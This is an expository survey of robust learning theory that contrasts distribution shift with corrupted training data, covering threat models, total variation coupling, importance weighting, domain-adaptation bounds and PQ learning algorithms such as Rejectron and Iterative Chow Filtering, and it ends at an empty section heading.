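# Distribution shift and corrupted training data: two threat models in robust learning

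## What a threat model for learning specifies

Robust learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that still work when something is wrong with their data. The standard theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from the same distribution on which the learned rule will be used. That assumption can fail in two ways, each with a large literature. In distribution shift, the training examples are uncorrupted, but the learned rule is used on data from a different distribution. In data corruption, someone or something has added, deleted or altered training examples. To prove anything about either, a theorist first writes down a threat model, which specifies what may go wrong with the data, by how much, and what the party causing it knows. Theorists call that party the adversary, even when it is a faulty sensor or a careless annotator.

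### Learning from honest examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, explain the setting with papayas. Someone on an island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Each papaya tasted gives one labelled example: an input $x$ (colour and softness) and a label $y$ (1 for tasty, 0 for not). A distribution $D$ over such pairs describes how often each combination turns up. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that maps inputs to labels, and its true error, or risk, is the chance that it gets a fresh draw wrong:

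$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

The learner cannot compute this number because $D$ is unknown, but it can compute the empirical error, the share of its $n$ training examples that $h$ gets wrong. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the hypothesis with the lowest empirical error from a hypothesis class $H$ that the learner fixed in advance, for instance all rectangles in the colour-softness plane. Without this restriction, ERM could pick a rule that memorises the good papayas already tasted and rejects every other fruit, which has an empirical error of zero but may be useless.

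For a finite class the proof that ERM works is short, and it shows where the trouble will come from. Suppose some hypothesis in $H$ makes no errors at all. Take a bad one, with true error above $\varepsilon$. A single random example fails to expose it with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. The draws are independent, so all $n$ examples fail to expose it with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Summing over the class, the chance that any bad hypothesis survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and this falls below $\delta$ once

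$$n \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hypotheses, ERM returns a rule whose error is at most about 1.2%, with 99% confidence. Learning theorists call such a rule probably approximately correct (PAC). When no hypothesis in the class is perfect, the goal is an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best one available, so $\varepsilon$ measures excess error.

The argument uses two properties of the data. The bound $1-\varepsilon$ on a single example holds only because the examples come from the distribution that defines the error, and multiplying the bounds requires the examples to be independent. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, remarks that the training and deployment distributions are typically the same in the field, and that this is usually crucial for rigorous results. Under distribution shift, they differ.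 An adversary who looks at the sample before tampering with it also removes independence, even if every label is correct. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) studies an adversary who adds only correctly labelled points but chooses them after seeing the original ones, which makes the examples dependent on each other.

### Before or after the decision

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish three distributions. Honest data come from $P$, the training sample actually comes from $P_{\text{train}}$, and the learned rule meets data from $P_{\text{use}}$ in use. If all three are the same, the remaining danger is overfitting, in which the rule fits the accidents of a finite sample. Under distribution shift, only $P_{\text{use}}$ differs from $P$, while under contamination, only $P_{\text{train}}$ does.

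In both cases, the error that matters is the error on $P_{\text{use}}$. Under contamination, this is the clean distribution, even though the learner may never see a clean sample. For example, if spammers mislabel part of the mail that trains a filter, the filter's owner still wants it to sort ordinary mail correctly. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) defines the problem as predicting the clean pattern from samples drawn from a corrupted distribution.

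One example can illustrate both distribution shift and corrupted training data. The training set has 1,000 examples, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and the test population is half A and half B.

Blanchet and colleagues place contamination before the learner's choice of a hypothesis and distribution shift after it. A learner with a contaminated sample has corrupted data mixed with clean data, and can try to find the corruption and undo it. A learner facing a shift has a clean sample with no evidence of the shift, so the best it can do is choose a hypothesis that performs acceptably across a range of possible test distributions. The first situation leads to a min-min optimization problem and the second to a min-max problem. "Before" and "after" refer to logical order more than to time. In the running example, the population may have been half B for years before anyone collected the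 data, but this still counts as a shift after the choice because the labelled sample contains no evidence of it.

Distribution shift also differs from an attack on individual inputs, in which an attacker perturbs a particular input until the trained model errs. Vepakomma, in *Robustness in train and test time*, groups the two together as test-time problems. A defense against one threat does not necessarily protect against another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs, may protect a classifier against small perturbations and still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted through the training data.

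### What the adversary may change, and what it knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Theoretical threat models are narrower and more precise.

A threat model for learning first specifies whether the adversary may change the labels, the inputs, or both. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) uses a single cost function to describe both the kind of change allowed and the amount. The function $\rho(z,z')$ gives the cost of turning example $z$ into example $z'$, and the average cost over the sample may not exceed 1. If every change has cost $1/\eta$, the adversary can alter at most a fraction $\eta$ of the sample. If, in addition, any change to an input has infinite cost, the adversary can only change labels.

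The fraction $\eta$ is the contamination rate, and it measures gross corruption. *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of University of Washington course notes, uses this term when a limited share of the points can be changed without restriction. The notes contrast it with constrained corruption, where every point may change but only in a restricted way.

The possible damage depends on who picks the targets as well as on the rate. Diochnos uses this distinction to separate poisoning from noise. A poisoner chooses which examples to alter, up to a budget, whereas under noise a random mechanism decides where tampering can occur. If $\eta$ is 5% in the running example, a poisoner can alter 50 examples and may take all of them from group B, which is half of the learner's data on that group. If a coin toss picks each target instead, the adversary can alter about five of B's 100 examples.

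An adversary's knowledge depends on when it acts. An oblivious adversary changes the distribution before anyone draws the sample, while an adaptive adversary sees the drawn sample and edits it. The term "oblivious" is slightly misleading, because *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) defines this adversary as knowing everything about the true distribution and the learner's algorithm. It lacks only the particular draws, which stay independent. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) express the difference between the two adversaries as an order of quantifiers. A learner withstands an oblivious adversary if, for every permitted distribution, it succeeds on most samples from that distribution, and it withstands an adaptive adversary if, for most clean samples, it succeeds on every permitted edit.

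Theorists tend to assume a powerful adversary. In *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, the adversary knows the samples and the algorithm and has unlimited computing power. Few real attackers have these advantages, and NIST calls attacks with minimal knowledge of the system the most practical. The argument for assuming such a strong adversary is that a defence proved against it does not depend on keeping anything secret.

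A learning problem also needs an assumption about the clean data, which the Washington notes include in the problem's definition. Without some structure in that data, nobody can tell whether a given sample is clean. Bahng and Zhang point out that if the clean distribution can be anything, 1% corruption is enough to make its mean impossible to estimate. A distant cluster containing 1% of the points could come from the adversary or from the clean distribution, and the mean depends on which it is.

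### Total variation distance and coupling

A limit on how far an oblivious adversary may move a distribution requires a distance between distributions. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a way of drawing a pair $(X,Y)$ jointly so that $X$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $Y$ on its own has distribution $Q$. Total variation distance equals the smallest value of $\Pr[X \neq Y]$ that any coupling achieves, and this second description is often more useful in proofs.

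For example, let $X$ be a fair coin, Bernoulli(1/2), and let $Y$ be Bernoulli($1/2+\eta$). Their probabilities of showing 1 differ by $\eta$, and no event has a larger difference, so the total variation distance is $\eta$. If the coins are tossed independently, they disagree half the time, however small $\eta$ is. To couple them more tightly, pick one random number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, set $X=1$ when $U<1/2$, and set $Y=1$ when $U<1/2+\eta$. Each coin still has the right bias, but they disagree only when $U$ lands between $1/2$ and $1/2+\eta$, which happens with probability $\eta$. No coupling can make them disagree less often, because $Y$ must show 1 more often than $X$ by $\eta$, and that excess can only come from tosses where $Y$ is 1 and $X$ is 0.

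The same construction works in general, as the University of Washington's *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) proves by splitting each distribution into a part the two share and a leftover. With probability $1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, the coupling draws a single value from the shared part and uses it for both $X$ and $Y$. Otherwise, it draws $X$ from the leftover of $P$ and $Y$ from the leftover of $Q$.

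Suppose $\eta$ is 5% and there are 1,000 tosses. The coupling then yields two lists that differ in about 50 places. The second list can be described as 1,000 independent tosses of a biased coin or as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin in which someone turned about 50 zeros into ones, and nothing in the list favours either description.

### Weaker and stronger threat models

Threat model A is weaker than threat model B if, for every strategy of A's adversary, B's adversary has a strategy that produces the same distribution of training samples and the same test distribution.

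Guarantees then carry over from B to A. If an algorithm succeeds with probability $1-\delta$ whatever B's adversary does, it also does so against A's adversary, because B's adversary can do anything A's can. Impossibility results carry over from A to B, because B's adversary can copy any strategy that defeats every learner under A.

The adversary often cannot achieve exact imitation. Suppose B's adversary may edit exactly 50 of the 1,000 fair tosses. The coupling requires 50 edits on average, and nearly half the time it requires more. The Washington notes address this by using a slightly larger budget, $(1+c)\eta$ in place of $\eta$, so that the chance of exceeding it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With 75 edits allowed, this happens in fewer than one in a thousand samples. By the definition of total variation distance, if the imitated distribution over whole samples is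 within $\tau$ of the original, then the probability of any event, including the learner's failure, differs by at most $\tau$.

The coins show how an impossibility result for an oblivious adversary carries over to an adaptive one. A learner who sees tosses from a 55% coin cannot tell whether the coin has that bias or is fair and an oblivious adversary with $\eta$ at 5% shifted the distribution. Any estimate of the true bias is off by at least 2.5 percentage points in one of the two cases, and more tosses do not help. An adaptive adversary with a slightly larger budget can imitate the oblivious one, so the same limit applies there. In the other direction, Bahng and Zhang show that an algorithm that withstands an adversary who edits the sample also works, up to constant factors in its error, when the data are unedited but come from a distribution close to the assumed one.

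Some pairs of threat models have no weaker member. An adversary who may relabel 10% of the examples and one who may replace 5% of them each have strategies that the other cannot copy. The ordering also doesn't rank threats by how likely they are or how much damage they typically do. In 2015 van Rooyen and Williamson wrote that there was no general way to compare how hard learning is under different kinds of corruption, and Blanc and Valiant later called the relationship between the various adversaries surprisingly under-explored. Comparing shift with corruption is further complicated because the definition requires the test distribution to match as well as the training data, and a shift changes the test distribution while contamination does not.

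## Learning from honest data when the test distribution changes

A learner with an honest sample can prepare for a different test distribution if it has some information about how that distribution differs from the training distribution. Often it has unlabelled test inputs. For example, a hospital adopting a diagnostic model trained elsewhere has scans of its own patients long before their diagnoses are confirmed. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, and $L_P(h)$ and $L_Q(h)$ the error of a hypothesis $h$ on each. The goal is to find an $h$ with low $L_Q(h)$, but all the learner's labels come from $P$.

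### What can shift

The probability of an input $x$ together with its label $y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but $P(y\mid x)$, the rule linking inputs to labels, stays the same. The running example is a covariate shift if the input reveals the group and members of each group look the same in training as in the test population. Then only the group proportions change, from 90:10 to 50:50.

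Under label shift, the label frequencies change but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In an epidemic, more people are ill, but the illness causes the same symptoms. Suppose 90% of ill people cough and 10% of healthy people do. When 1% of the population is ill, a person with a cough has an 8% chance of being ill. When 20% are ill, the chance is 69%. So label shift can change the best prediction for a given input, which covariate shift cannot do. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) models a mixed case in which the label and some of the features shift together, as when an illness spreads mainly among the old.

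The third possibility is concept shift, a change in the labelling rule. If an email provider redefines spam, the same messages arrive but some of the old labels are now wrong. A learner cannot detect this from unlabelled test inputs, because their distribution has not changed. Most of the theory therefore starts from covariate shift and accounts for a change in the rule with an extra error term.

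### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the learner can write the test error as an average over the training distribution. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the derivation, which for a finite set of inputs is

$$L_Q(h) = \sum_x Q(x)\Pr[h(x)\neq y \mid x] = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\Pr[h(x)\neq y\mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\big],$$

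with $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. The second step multiplies and divides by $P(x)$. The third uses the assumption that the labelling rule is the same under $P$ and $Q$. The learner then runs ERM as usual, except that a mistake on $x$ counts $w(x)$ times. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this method, called importance weighting, to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

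In the running example, group A makes up 90% of the training data and 50% of the test population, so each A example has weight $0.5/0.9 = 5/9$. Each B example has weight $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The 900 A examples have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 B examples.

The weights can change which hypothesis is selected. Suppose one hypothesis errs on 2% of A and 30% of B, while another errs on 10% of each. On the training distribution, the first has an error of 4.8% and the second 10%, so ERM selects the first. On the test population, the first has an error of 16% and the second still 10%. Weighted ERM estimates these test errors and selects the second.

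The price is a noisier estimate. Half of the total weight now rests on 100 examples, and a few unusual ones among them can move the result a lot. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900\cdot(5/9)^2 + 100\cdot 5^2} \approx 360.$$

The 1,000 weighted examples are worth about as much as 360 examples drawn directly from the test population. If B had made up only 1% of the training data, its weight would have been 50 and the effective sample size about 40.

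Maia Polo and Vicente connect this heuristic to a generalization bound. As the sample grows, the ratio $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]$, and the gap between weighted training error and test error has a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}/n}$. In the running example, the bound is 1.67 times as large as it would be without a shift. They also prove that adding features to the input cannot raise the limiting ratio. If several independent features each shift as much as the group does, the ratios multiply, so five such features would leave about six effective examples out of 1,000. They therefore recommend selecting features before weighting.

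Bounds of this type require $\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)^2]$ to be finite, and *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that practical problems often fail this condition. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same quantity to justify penalising or clipping large weights, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

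So far we have assumed the weights are known, but the learner usually has to estimate them from unlabelled test inputs. Much of the theory assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) still described guarantees for algorithms in this area as sparse. They gave efficient algorithms for a basic subproblem, estimating the average of an unknown bounded function over the test inputs from its values on the training inputs. A learner with no test inputs can't estimate the weights and may turn to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which guards against a set of possible test distributions.

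Weighting also doesn't always help. It helped above because neither hypothesis was good on both groups, so the learner had to trade one group off against the other. If the class contains the true rule, the learner doesn't face this trade-off. Shimodaira showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is then asymptotically optimal, and weighting only adds noise. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows in a single model that ignoring a shift that matters causes bias and that correcting for one that doesn't matter increases risk.

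Large neural networks complicate importance weighting further. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained deep networks with various importance weights and found that the weights mattered early in training but had less effect as it continued, provided the network could separate the training data. A network that classifies every training example correctly has a weighted error of zero under any weights. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the failures had all occurred with exponentially-tailed losses, such as cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The finding therefore applies to a common way of training networks and does not invalidate the identity behind importance weighting.

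### Inputs that never occurred in training

Suppose the training set contains nobody from group B. The weight for B would be $0.5/0$, and no other weight would help because there are no examples to apply it to. Two hypotheses that agree on A and give opposite answers everywhere on B have the same training error. Their errors on B add up to 100%, so one of them has a test error of at least 25%, and the learner can't tell which. Importance weighting therefore requires that every input possible under $Q$ is also possible under $P$.

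Even the definition of covariate shift becomes awkward here, since it compares the labelling rules of $P$ and $Q$ at the same input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing training inputs with test inputs using optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another while moving probability as little as possible. It then compares the labels in each pair. This measures how much the labelling rule changes, but it doesn't supply the missing labels.

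An unchanged labelling rule is not enough to guarantee success when the test distribution changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: that the input distributions are similar, that some hypothesis in the class does well on both distributions, and that the labelling rule is the same. Dropping either of the first two makes success impossible to guarantee, even if the other two hold. They also found pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

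The learner also needs enough examples to tell whether the two distributions overlap, which is hard when there are vastly more possible inputs than examples, because hardly any test input then coincides with a training input. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. They also show that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect.

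### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known general bound on test error drops the assumption of an unchanged labelling rule and instead measures what goes wrong without it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every hypothesis $h$ in a class $H$ satisfies

$$L_Q(h) \le L_P(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error on the training distribution. The second measures how different $P$ and $Q$ look to hypotheses in $H$:

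$$\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

The last term is the joint error, the lowest sum of training and test error that any one hypothesis achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in H}\,[L_P(h) + L_Q(h)].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the hypothesis that achieves $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong on a test input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $L_Q(h) \le L_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h\neq h^*]$. By definition of the divergence, the probability that they disagree differs between $Q$ and $P$ by at most $\frac12 d_{H\Delta H}$. On $P$, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $\Pr_P[h\neq h^*] \le L_P(h) + L_P(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

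The divergence never exceeds the total variation distance, which covers all events, not only disagreements between hypotheses. It is also possible to estimate the divergence from unlabelled data if $H$ has a finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way), whereas the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions can't be accurately estimated from finite samples.

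The learner can't estimate the joint error $\lambda$ without test labels, but a lot can depend on it. Suppose soft papayas taste good and firm ones bad in group A, the reverse is true in group B, and half of each group is soft. This labelling rule is the same in training and test, but group B makes up 10% of the training population and 50% of the test population. If the hypotheses may use only softness, predicting "soft means good" has an error of 10% in training and 50% on the test population. No hypothesis in this class has a lower sum, so $\lambda$ is 60%. The divergence is zero because both distributions contain the same share of soft fruit. The learner therefore sees a low training error and, in the unlabelled data, no shift that this class could detect, but every hypothesis in the class is wrong on half of the test population.

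The bound can also be very loose. In the earlier example with group membership visible, the total variation distance between the training and test inputs is 0.4. The divergence term is also 0.4 for a class that contains two hypotheses that disagree on exactly group B. For the hypothesis with 4.8% training error, the bound is then 44.8% plus $\lambda$, while the true test error is 16%.

Many domain adaptation methods try to shrink the divergence by learning features that look alike in training and test data, assuming that $\lambda$ is small. But $\lambda$ rises if the features bring together inputs with different labels, so a smaller divergence does not guarantee a lower test error. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that the features learned by one network trained this way had a much higher optimal joint error than those of an ordinary pre-trained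 network.

### PQ learning

All of the above requires the learner to answer every test input. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the learner abstain. Their example is a system that learned to find abnormalities in lung scans from before 2019 and is then given scans of patients with COVID-19. The system has no basis for labelling these scans, but it may be able to detect that they differ from its training data.

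In their framework, PQ learning, the learner sees labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it is willing to use $h$. No assumption limits how different $P$ and $Q$ may be, although the labelling rule $f$ must stay the same. With high probability, the output must satisfy two guarantees:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\le\varepsilon.$$

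The first guarantee limits mistakes on the test distribution. The second limits abstentions on the training distribution, which rules out a learner that avoids mistakes by rejecting everything. No useful limit on test abstentions can hold in general, because if the test inputs are all of a kind never seen in training, the learner should reject every one.

The limit on abstentions on $Q$ still depends on the shift. By the coupling argument from the previous section, the abstention rate on $Q$ exceeds the rate on $P$ by at most the total variation distance, which is 40 percentage points in the running example. A second bound is tighter here because no input is more than five times as common in the test population as in training. A learner that abstains on at most 1% of the training distribution therefore abstains on at most 5% of the test population. Those abstentions may all fall on group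 B, in which case they would amount to 10% of the group. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where an underrepresented group would bear the abstentions, and advise collecting more diverse data instead.

The Rejectron algorithm first runs ERM to get $h$. It then looks for another hypothesis $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Since both fit the training data equally well, the algorithm rejects all inputs on which they differ. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs and stops when no such $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test sample.

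The first guarantee follows by contradiction. The true rule $f$ is in the class and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs without rejecting them, $f$ would qualify as the next $c$, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The second guarantee holds because the algorithm never rejects a training example, and a standard generalization argument extends this to fresh draws from $P$.

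This reasoning doesn't require the test inputs to be random. An adversary may choose them after seeing the training data, the true rule, the classifier $h$ and the algorithm's code, as long as the learner picks $S$ last. The learner does need to see the unlabelled test inputs. Otherwise, an adversary could find one input on which $h$ errs and submit it repeatedly, and the learner couldn't notice the suspicious cluster.

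The guarantee requires more data than learning without a distribution shift. For a class of VC dimension $d$, Rejectron achieves error and rejection rates of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with an error rate of order $d/n$ when $P=Q$. Reducing the rates from 10% to 1% therefore takes roughly 100 times as many examples instead of 10 times. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to imitation learning, in which the learner copies an expert over many steps. The learner may stop when it can no longer act reliably.

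Computation is a harder problem because Rejectron calls ERM as a subroutine, and ERM is NP-hard for very simple classes. A follow-up by Kalai and Kanade, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), replaced ERM with a weaker subroutine. It also showed that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, a model with one-sided errors. Reliable learning is already hard for simple classes, so efficient algorithms need some assumption about the training inputs.

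### Iterative Chow Filtering

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient PQ learner for training inputs from well-behaved distributions, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on strings of $d$ bits. The test distribution can be anything. The classes the learner covers include formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), such as "(soft and orange) or (red and not bruised)". A DNF formula is true when at least one of its conditions holds, where each condition is an AND of features or their negations.

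With many features, almost every test input is new, so the algorithm compares averages of low-degree polynomials over the training and test inputs instead of checking whether each test input occurred in training. This works if each rule $f$ in the class has two such polynomials that sandwich it, $p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)$ for every $x$, with a small average gap between them on the training distribution. An earlier algorithm by Goel and colleagues needed a small average squared gap, and the best known polynomials that achieve this for DNF formulas have a far higher degree.

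The algorithm has a parameter $R>1$ that sets how reluctant it is to reject. It proceeds as follows.

1. It fits a low-degree polynomial to the labelled training data by minimising the average absolute error, and turns the polynomial into a classifier $\hat f$ with values 0 and 1.
2. On a sample of training inputs, it considers the low-degree polynomials $p$ for which the average of $\hat f(x)|p(x)|$ is very small, and likewise those for which the average of $(1-\hat f(x))|p(x)|$ is very small. The factor $\hat f(x)$ restricts attention to inputs that the classifier labels 1, and $1-\hat f(x)$ to those it labels 0. Averages of a classifier times a polynomial term are called Chow parameters, which gives the method its name.
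3. It discards any test input at which one of these quantities exceeds a fixed cap. Such inputs are very rare in training.
4. Among the polynomials from step 2, it searches for the one whose average over the remaining test inputs is highest. If even this average is at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops.
5. Otherwise the test inputs have a statistic that the training inputs do not. The algorithm finds a threshold such that the share of test inputs above it is at least $R$ times the share of training inputs above it, plus a small margin. It removes those test inputs and returns to step 4.

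The final selector applies the same cap and thresholds to any new input. A suitable threshold always exists in step 5. An average is the sum of the shares above each threshold, so if the test share were too small at every threshold, the test average would also be small and the algorithm would have stopped in step 4. Each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the original test sample, which limits the number of rounds.

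The rejection rate is bounded because every removed region's share of the test sample is at least $R$ times its share of the training sample. The removed test shares add up to at most 1, so the removed training shares add up to at most about $1/R$.

For the error, consider accepted test inputs where $\hat f$ predicts 1 but the true label is 0. Their share is at most the average of $\hat f(x)(1-p_{\text{down}}(x))$ over the accepted test inputs, because $p_{\text{down}}$ never exceeds the true rule. The filter ensures that this average is at most about $R$ times its value in training. There, the sandwich is tight, so the value is close to the training error of this kind. The opposite mistake works the same way with $p_{\text{up}}$. Altogether,

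$$\Pr_Q[\hat f(x)\neq y\ \text{and accepted}] \le \lambda_{\text{test}} + R\,(\lambda_{\text{train}} + \text{opt}_{\text{train}}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ are the two parts of the joint error $\lambda$, and $\text{opt}_{\text{train}}$ is the lowest training error in the class. If one rule in the class labels both distributions perfectly, only $\varepsilon$ remains.

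The factor $R$ is necessary because the accepted test inputs need not resemble the training distribution as a whole. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, the test inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and $\hat f$ predicts 1 for $x\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Then $\hat f$ averages 1/2 on the training data and 1 on the test data. Although every test input lies in the training range, no selector can make these averages equal without rejecting a large part of the training distribution. Requiring the test average to be at most $R$ times the training average avoids this problem. In the running example the largest importance weight is 5, so with $R$ above 5 the change in group proportions alone would cause hardly any rejections.

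A larger $R$ means fewer rejections but a weaker error guarantee. If $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ is 1% and $R=10$, the learner rejects at most 10% of the training distribution, and $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\text{opt}_{\text{train}}$ together contribute at most 20% to the error. No algorithm can avoid this trade-off in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues had already found cases where either the error or the rejection rate must be of order $\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{train}}}$, which is 10% here.

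For a DNF formula of size $s$ over $d$ uniformly random bits, the new PQ learner runs in time $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ for constant error and rejection rates. The best previous PQ learner took $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$. Quadrupling the formula's size roughly doubles the old exponent but increases the new one only slightly. The new running time is quasipolynomial, like that of the classic algorithm for learning DNF formulas without shift, so tolerating an arbitrary test distribution no longer adds an exponential factor to the running time. For thresholds of degree-2 polynomials, the time falls from exponential in $d$ to polynomial. It is an open question whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials.

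Filters like this first became standard in work on corrupted training data, where they remove training points. Here the filter uses the training sample as the reference and removes only test points.

### Rejecting the whole test set

A simpler alternative is to accept or reject the test set as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, then either rejects the test set or accepts it and returns a classifier. Any classifier it returns must have low test error (soundness), and it must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution (completeness). Both conditions must hold with high probability.

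One of their algorithms compares the low-degree moments of the test inputs, such as means and correlations, with those of the training distribution. It rejects if any differ noticeably, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This avoids computing the divergence from the domain-adaptation bound, which takes exponential time with all known algorithms, even for halfspaces, which separate two classes by a flat boundary. But when no hypothesis fits both distributions perfectly, no learner of this type can avoid an error of order $\lambda$, the joint error.

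Certifying a classifier on the test set can be much harder than learning it. For monotone functions of $d$ bits, ordinary learning takes time about $2^{\sqrt d}$ for a fixed error, but any testable learner needs time exponential in $d$.

The basic definition lets the learner reject after the slightest shift, so in the running example it could refuse the entire test population, including the half from group A. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use their filter to build a tolerant version, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test inputs is at most $\theta$. But its error bound is always larger than $\theta$, and accepting the running example would require a $\theta$ of 40%, so the bound would exceed 40%.

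If nothing restricts the training distribution, rejecting individual inputs is no harder than rejecting a whole test set, at least up to polynomial factors in running time. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) turn any learner that rejects whole test sets into a PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs. If the original learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ guarantees. If it rejects, it has distinguished the test distribution from the training distribution, and swapping test inputs for training inputs one at a time yields a rule that distinguishes single inputs slightly better than chance. Repeated use of such rules splits the input space into regions. The PQ learner rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs and uses the original learner's classifier in the regions where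 that learner accepts.

Hardness results also carry over. Learning halfspaces with the option to reject the whole test set is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas from arbitrary distributions, a long-standing open problem. The same paper gives an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that avoids this difficulty by asking for the labels of training inputs it chooses before it sees the test set.

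### What the guarantees assume about the training data

Each of these methods relies on a trustworthy training sample. Importance weighting replaces draws from $Q$ with weighted draws from $P$, so the examples must come from $P$. The domain-adaptation bound includes the training error, which the learner estimates by counting mistakes against the training labels. Rejectron requires the true rule to fit all of those labels, and Iterative Chow Filtering assesses test inputs by how much they differ from the training inputs. Some versions allow noisy labels and include the resulting error in $\lambda$, but they still assume that training examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

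Goldwasser and colleagues allow one small exception, in which an adversary adds correctly labeled training examples to the $n$ honest ones without removing or changing any of them. Rejectron's guarantee still holds with a small adjustment, because the true rule still fits the larger set.

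## When distribution shift is a special case of data corruption

The methods above take the training distribution $P$ as the reference and measure how far the test distribution $Q$ is from it. We can instead treat $Q$ as the clean distribution and a sample from $P$ as a corrupted sample from $Q$. When the two distributions are close in total variation distance, the corruption is small, and an algorithm that tolerates edits to its training data also tolerates the shift. When they are far apart, this argument gives a guarantee too weak to use, even though learning may still be easy.

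### Turning a test sample into a training sample

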